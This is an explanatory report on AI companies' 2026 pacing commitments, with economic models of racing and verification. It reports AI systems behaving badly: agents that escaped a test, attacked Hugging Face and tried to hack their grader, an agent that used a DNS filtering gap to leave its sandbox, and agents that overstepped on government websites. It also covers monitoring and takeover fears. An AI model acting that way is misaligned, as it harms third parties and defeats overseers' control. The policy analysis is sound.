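# Verifying and publicising commitments among AI developers to slow the pace of development

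## What AI developers have promised about the pace of development

A commitment to slow AI development is a company's promise to limit how fast it makes its AI models more capable. Campaigners have asked for such promises since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. The leading companies kept racing for the next three years. But between August and November 2026, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) twice stopped part of its training, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) postponed a training run, and the leaders of four rival companies said on the same Saturday that the industry should slow down. Outsiders have had little besides the companies' own word to judge whether the industry has slowed down.

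### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In the United States, the frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. All of them depend on compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run a model.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the long initial stage, a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Inference means running the trained model, either for customers or for the company's own researchers. A company can stop any one of these three activities and continue the others.

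Capabilities research is research and development meant to make models more capable, as distinct from safety research or serving customers. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend and to respond to human oversight. Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. It is the main reason the subject became urgent in 2026, because if each model helps to build the next one faster, less time is left for safety work.

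Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping development, while a pause temporarily stops a stated activity altogether. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Every pause that a company announced in 2026 stopped some activities and let others continue, so each announcement needs close reading.

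### The July statement and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says that each company and each country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

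The signatories promised nothing themselves, which is a little odd because they included people with real influence over how fast their own companies move. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that the statement helps to establish common knowledge that companies might need a way to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. He added that he would like the companies to start designing a way to coordinate before the government got involved.

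That same month a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. OpenAI responded by halting frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

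Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can plan and carry out novel cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The company would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

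OpenAI disclosed the extent of its slowdown on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and the Astra workloads that met the new security requirements went ahead, while "a significant number" of other Astra workloads were on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored.

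Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in response to safety concerns, and noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. The August episode is an unusually good test case because OpenAI had publicly promised to pause at a defined level and acted when a model approached it. But OpenAI also ran the tests, interpreted them, and chose which training to stop, and it told the public about the two-week pause after it had ended.

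### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September and gave two reasons for writing it. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, but he now thought an extra year or two would be worth having.

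His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's. They verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
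2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that parts of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

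Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei did not commit it to any limits on pace. He also said that democracies could slow down by no more than the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises several levels of difficulty that Amodei described for agreements with rival governments. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could improve safety a lot. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped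 missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. In the statements Berkowitz quotes, none of the three named a rate, a date or a training run. Within days, Altman went further and said that OpenAI too would admit embedded evaluators.

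Late that night David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know the appeal was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they bind, or an election-season stunt.

### OpenAI's second pause and the White House Accord

OpenAI paused training again later that month. On 20 September an agent working on an information-retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its restricted training environment. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, citing OpenAI's incident report, says in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced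 that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any inference in which they used tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. OpenAI also said it would not restart the training run in which the escape happened.

OpenAI announced the pause on the same day that it disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026,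 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

It is unclear when this pause began. KQED's report dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the disclosure about government websites. OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. If OpenAI's account is right, the pause was almost half over before the public heard of it. The condition for ending it was the company's own confidence, which nobody outside could measure.

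On 29 September, with that pause still in force, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

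- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
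- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord is a promise about supervision, and none of its four layers limits how fast anyone may train a model. It created no new legal duty, though the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

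### The announcements of 30 November

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a federal law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He wanted states to be free to set stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they complied with the law. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported both points but considered Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

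Anthropic had already delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's argument that the delay is a real sacrifice because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

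Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. However, Rojas notes from the footnotes that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

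Anthropic also adopted a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. The company will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends that legislation require the whole industry to wait at least 60 days.

That day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported. They offered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the proposal does not slow anyone until rivals accept it.

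### What is known of private contacts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating an industry standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. A few days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays the remark from Bloomberg, along with Lehane's view that collective safety was too important to wait for an exemption from antitrust law. Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

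Standards and safety collaboration fall some way short of an agreement to slow development. The closest to direct evidence on pace comes from inside OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), again citing Bloomberg, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. He did so at a company-wide meeting shortly before the essay appeared. Raising the idea with staff is still far from having terms that competitors have accepted.

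No private agreement on pace has been shown to exist. Chatbot subscribers alleged one in a lawsuit filed in September, but the suit rests on the executives' public statements. Although a secret deal might leave little trace, the slowdowns that did happen do not look synchronised. OpenAI stopped in August and September after alarms of its own. Anthropic delayed in November without citing an alarm, while Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google kept up frequent model updates.

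### Four kinds of promise

A promise about the pace of development can be private, known only to the company that makes it or the companies that are party to it, or public, with published terms. It can also be verified or unverified. Verifying a promise means gathering evidence from which someone other than the promising company can judge whether it keeps its word. Publishing a promise does not verify it, and two companies could in principle verify a promise that they never publish. Of the four possible combinations, one covers almost all the commitments of 2026.

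| | No outside check reported | Outside check in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | OpenAI's two pauses; Anthropic's training delay, release pause and 14-day wait; the four layers of the White House Accord; OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators | Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators |
| **Private** | None shown to exist | None shown to exist |

The accord's place in the table is debatable because one of its layers is an outside auditor. That auditor would examine a company's controls once they exist, but neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions anyone responsible for confirming that the six companies have set up the layers.

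Anthropic's delay shows the doubts that an unchecked promise leaves. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks, and the compute, on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a sham after such a public statement. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is a sacrifice for Anthropic whatever the training schedule was. Both replies have some force, but neither would let a rival establish what Anthropic was using its chips for in December.

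Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is easier to check, because the evaluators know whether they have been let in. Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. Their access does not by itself confirm the delay, and the only finding on speed so far suggests that development has become faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

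## Why developers race and when an agreement to slow down can hold

The four company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 set no limit on their own pace, but all four may have been sincere. A company can want everyone to slow down and still lose if it slows down while its rivals carry on. Economists have studied this problem for decades in patent races, arms build-ups and price-fixing rings, and their models help to show when a promise of restraint might last.

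### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

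A team earns 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is small, skimping on safety can easily decide the winner.

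Suppose a team trims its precautions slightly. It becomes a little more likely to win, which it prefers to a rival winning. It also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The team keeps trimming until the gain from cutting further no longer exceeds the loss. But every other team does the same, so nobody pulls ahead and whichever AI comes first is more dangerous. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

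If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose complete safety (s = 1), while five teams choose s = 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a more recent paper, also links having more competitors to greater danger. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Past a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

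### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know different amounts, and found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at full enmity:

| What each team knows | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

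A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. Since the strongest team wins, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which can happen even when both are strong. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The curse does not always apply. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent under full knowledge and 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability.

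This is an awkward result for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open, but it depends on an assumption that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed. In the older model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore gave the first of two competitors this chance of winning:

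exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

k₁ and k₂ are the two competitors' scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and a 65 percent chance at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high, meaning that a small lead is worth a lot. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous above about m = 6. Competitors relax when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. This second effect is weaker when a small lead is worth little.

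Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate public figures might have prevented part of that build-up. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly revealed a close rival, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite programme. These cases are only weak evidence about companies, because they concern governments and were chosen to illustrate the model.

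Amodei describes American frontier developers as close together. If recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a lasting one, their race is also decisive, and publishing exactly how capable each company's unreleased models are could speed it up. But an inspector could confirm that a company has kept a promise to train below an agreed amount of compute without telling rivals how good the resulting model is.

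Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. A likely reason for the result is that a firm cannot respond to a rival's cheating if it cannot see the rival's progress.

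### When keeping the promise pays

*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that choose only once, but AI companies choose again with every training run, so if one cheats, its rivals may stop holding back in later runs. The simplest way to study this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. RAND, an American research organisation, applied the prisoner's dilemma to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

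Take two firms that have promised each other to slow down. Five quantities matter:

- R is each firm's payoff per period when both slow down.
- T is a firm's payoff in a period when it cheats and the other firm keeps its promise. It is larger than R.
- P is each firm's payoff per period when both race. It is smaller than R.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a payoff in the next period is worth today.
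- q is the chance per period that the other firm detects cheating. After detection, both firms race for good.

A firm that keeps its promise forever, facing a rival that does the same, earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A firm that cheats for one period earns T at once. With probability q the other firm notices, and the cheat can expect P in every later period, worth dP/(1 − d) today. With probability 1 − q the other firm notices nothing and the slowdown continues, worth dR/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays if

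R/(1 − d) ≥ T + q × dP/(1 − d) + (1 − q) × dR/(1 − d)

Subtracting dR/(1 − d) from both sides and rearranging gives

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

The right-hand side is what the firm gains by cheating once. The left-hand side is what it loses on average, namely the chance of detection multiplied by the value of all the cooperation that would then be lost. Solving for q gives the condition

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

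A firm that plans to cheat in every period until its rival notices faces exactly the same condition.

If R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, cooperation from the next period onwards is worth 27 today and racing is worth 9, so a firm caught cheating loses 18. If T = 5, cheating gains 2, and a detection chance of 2/18, or about 0.11, is enough to deter it. If T = 20, cheating gains 17 and the required chance is about 0.94. At T = 21 detection must be certain, and above that no monitoring is enough, because the firm would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

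The numbers are invented, but they illustrate when better verification helps. If the temptation to cheat is small, even a crude check that catches one cheat in nine is enough to sustain the agreement. A large temptation requires very good monitoring, and beyond some point no improvement in monitoring is enough by itself. The parties then have to change the incentives, for example through a law with heavy penalties.

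### How large the temptation is

Much of the disagreement about pacing is about the size of T. T is not far above R if a secret training run brings a few months of better sales, but if it brings lasting control over rivals, T may be larger than any threat of renewed racing can offset. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that the first to reach AGI gains decisive military, political and economic dominance, so the fear of coming second drives both sides to drop their safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They also argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, by much more than its advocates think. If they are right, T is lower than it appears to the developers who are racing.

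The risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, cheats included, can sometimes be enough to restrain developers. In the example with T = 5, suppose that one period of secret racing adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the firm's future, which is worth 27. By cheating, the firm loses 2.7 on average and gains only 2, so it would keep its promise even without monitoring.

But if the firm believes that its rival will run the same risk anyway, it has no reason to think its own restraint would prevent the disaster, so the risk doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes such a race, where even a huge shared danger slows no one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, high risk rules out perpetual racing. Shared danger therefore restrains companies only if they believe that the risk is high and that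 their own speed adds to it. A company that doubts either will be more tempted to cheat than its partners.

The repeated game also assumes that the race never ends. If both firms knew which period was the last, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in it. Neither would then keep the promise in the period before, and by the same reasoning the agreement would fail from the start. An uncertain end does less damage but still makes cheating harder to deter. If there is a one-in-three chance each period that the race ends for good, the discount factor in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The required chance of detection at T = 5 then rises from 0.11 to 0.67, and above T = 6 no amount of monitoring is enough.

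This is a problem for AI because the people most worried about the technology tend to think it could become decisive within a few years. The less time is left, the less the threat of renewed racing deters a developer from breaking an agreement. An agreement is therefore more likely to hold if it is made early, while nobody expects the next model to decide the race.

### Late and false alarms

Two AI companies that promise to slow down have the same problem as a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit competition among themselves. Each member wants the others to hold back and would like to cheat a little itself. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats policing as the central difficulty. A member of a price-fixing cartel cheats by quietly offering a customer a discount. The other members seldom see the offer, so they have to infer it from losing more customers than chance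 would explain. This evidence takes time to build up, and meanwhile the cheat keeps the profits.

Without inspections, an AI company's rivals would be in a similar position. They could watch its chip purchases, hiring and new models, but these would reveal a secret training run only late or ambiguously.

The example can also include a delay in detection. Suppose that cheating is always detected, but only after the cheat has collected T for L periods. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the earlier payoffs, the agreement can hold with a delay of up to six periods if T = 5, but only one period if T = 20. Suppose a period is a month and a rival learns of a secret run only when the model comes out four months later. The agreement can then hold if T = 5 but not if T = 20.

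*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by Edward Green and Robert Porter, deals with evidence that is misleading as well as slow. The firms in the model agree to restrict output, but they can see only the market price, not how much each firm produces. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand happened to be weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all compete hard for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

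In equilibrium no firm cheats, but the firms still have price wars whenever demand is weak enough. They all know that everyone was honest, but they have to punish each other anyway, because every firm would start to cheat if a low price had no consequences.

The same thing would happen to AI companies with an unreliable monitoring system. Suppose two honest companies face a false alarm in one period out of ten, and any alarm makes both race for good. With the earlier payoffs, the value of the agreement to each company falls from 30 to about 20.5. Racing from the start is worth 10, so false alarms remove nearly half the benefit of the agreement even if neither company cheats. They also weaken deterrence, because an honest company now has less to lose by cheating. To deter cheating at T = 5, the probability that cheating sets off the alarm must be at least about 0.31, compared with 0.11 without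 false alarms.

A shorter punishment is one remedy. If the companies race for five periods after an alarm and then slow down again, the agreement is worth about 24.6 to each of them. But because the threat is milder, monitoring has to be better, and the probability of an alarm when someone cheats has to be about 0.47.

More members make false alarms more frequent. If each company has a 5 percent chance per period of being wrongly accused, two companies together face a false alarm in about 10 percent of periods and five companies in about 23 percent. With five members, it also matters a great deal whether an alarm identifies the cheat. If the alarm does not, the only available punishment is for everyone to race, which punishes the honest companies too. A system for checking AI developers should therefore be judged on how well it clears the innocent as well as on how often it catches the guilty.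 Clearing the innocent will not be easy when a large safety experiment and a forbidden training run can use the same chips.

### Can one company start alone?

The discussion so far assumes that both firms have already made the promise. In October and November 2026, several writers on AI safety argued about whether a company should slow down before it has a deal. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) objected to a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined its supporters as people who believe a company worried about alignment must stop whether or not it expects the race to continue without it, and who have no plan for what happens if the race does continue.

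Alexander would prefer a long global pause, which he calls Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, applies if no such pause is possible. Under this plan, if the leading companies take alignment seriously, they stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, using AI that is almost superintelligent, and release a safer system just before the others catch up. A careful company that stops early and alone would lose the lead that this plan depends on.

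Plan C is less cautious than it sounds, because the careful companies have to stay ahead until the last moment. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is the same as openly accelerating in the belief that one's own side is the good one. In a later reply, partly reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. The repeated game suggests that this risk is large, because Plan C has the companies make their promise when they would gain most from breaking it and when the least time remains to punish a cheat.

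In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, or at least all its frontier training runs, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

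The payoffs used earlier show how much that last condition matters. Suppose a firm that slows down alone earns 0 instead of 1 in that period. If its rival then joins, both earn 3 instead of 1 from the next period on, a gain worth 18. A one-period trial pause therefore raises the firm's expected payoff if the chance that the rival joins is above 1 in 18, or about 6 percent. For a firm that would stay paused whatever its rival did, that chance would have to be above about 37 percent. A permanent pause also gives the rival less reason to join, since the rival earns T = 5 by racing against a permanently paused firm and only R = 3 by joining it.

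These calculations assume that a company can catch up after a pause. If customers and staff left for good, and the company lost 10 instead of 1 from the trial pause, the required chance would rise from 6 to 56 percent. Moving researchers to product work, as Irving suggests, should limit that loss.

Irving also thinks Alexander has made the game theory look too simple. Persuading a company to pause on condition that others do may be no easier than persuading it to pause outright. The conditional promise exposes the company to less risk, but the company then has to decide whether its rivals' behaviour counts as a response, and Irving points out that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. He would also let the first company define its pause to suit its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition to other companies later. This makes a pause easier to begin, but it also makes it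 harder for a rival to tell what it has to match.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to. He agrees with Alexander that the world needs a fallback in case a global pause fails, but he expects that reasonable calls for companies to stop will, on balance, help the fallback too.

None of the pauses of 2026 tested Irving's proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic both made resuming depend on their own view of their safety work, and neither said it would hold back for longer if its rivals joined. Anthropic also risked little if forecasters are right that its pause sets it back by only a few days. Because the delay is so short, a company can easily accept it alone, but its rivals have little reason to follow.

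### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among the leaders also has to survive competition from companies that never joined it, which reduces what members earn by holding back. If these outsiders take enough business to cut R from 3 to 2 in the example, a cheat who is detected loses only 9 instead of 18. With T = 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating triples, from 0.11 to 0.33. If R falls as far as P, members no longer gain from the agreement, and it ends even if nobody cheats.

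Chinese developers are the outsiders that American companies mention most. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argued in November that the race with China leaves room for a slowdown of about a month, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate it. In the same thread, StanislavKrym compared scores on an index of model capabilities from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to pass that score, on 23 April, which puts the lag at six months, in line with Amodei's estimate. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap between the best unreleased ones could be wider or narrower.

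A lead of that size allows only a limited slowdown. If the American companies stopped and their Chinese rivals kept up their present speed, a six-month lead would last six months. If the American companies instead slowed to half speed, it would last a year, and at four-fifths speed, two and a half years. The lead would last longer if the Chinese companies progress partly by learning from American models, because slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

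Even if Abu Baker is right that a month's delay is tolerable, a month may be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He recommends that the United States follow a sequence much like Irving's. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing.

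China might have its own reasons to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rivalry between states from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a lagging country will not use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that the country is not very capable. Neither condition can safely be assumed for China, whose AI companies are capable. *The IAEA Solution*, also from the Centre, describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact would require American companies or their government to share something valuable.

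Outsiders can also be domestic. An agreement among the three companies that Abu Baker names would leave out Meta and SpaceXAI, and any company with enough chips could join the race later. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* why this problem grows with time. Algorithms keep improving, and research on them is much harder to monitor than large stocks of chips. Each chip outside an agreement can therefore produce more capable AI every year, at least for a company with the best algorithms. An amount of compute that members could safely ignore when they signed might be enough for an outsider to overtake them a few years later.

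## What a promise to slow down would measure

Rivals and inspectors can check a promise to slow down only if it names something they can count, such as days, chips or test scores. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says the main problem with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". Opponents therefore accuse supporters of aims they do not hold, and supporters claim benefits it may not bring. Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI development soon. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

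Leicht distinguishes three ways to slow development. Input limits restrict the resources, such as compute, used to make AI more capable. Safety gates stop a developer until it meets a safety standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He would combine all three in sequence.

Safety gates are the hardest to express as a number. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a rule that companies must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They think such a rule would be ideal if regulators could apply it well, but concede that risk assessment is subjective. Two honest assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The other candidates measure something less important than risk but easier to observe.

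### Delaying a training run

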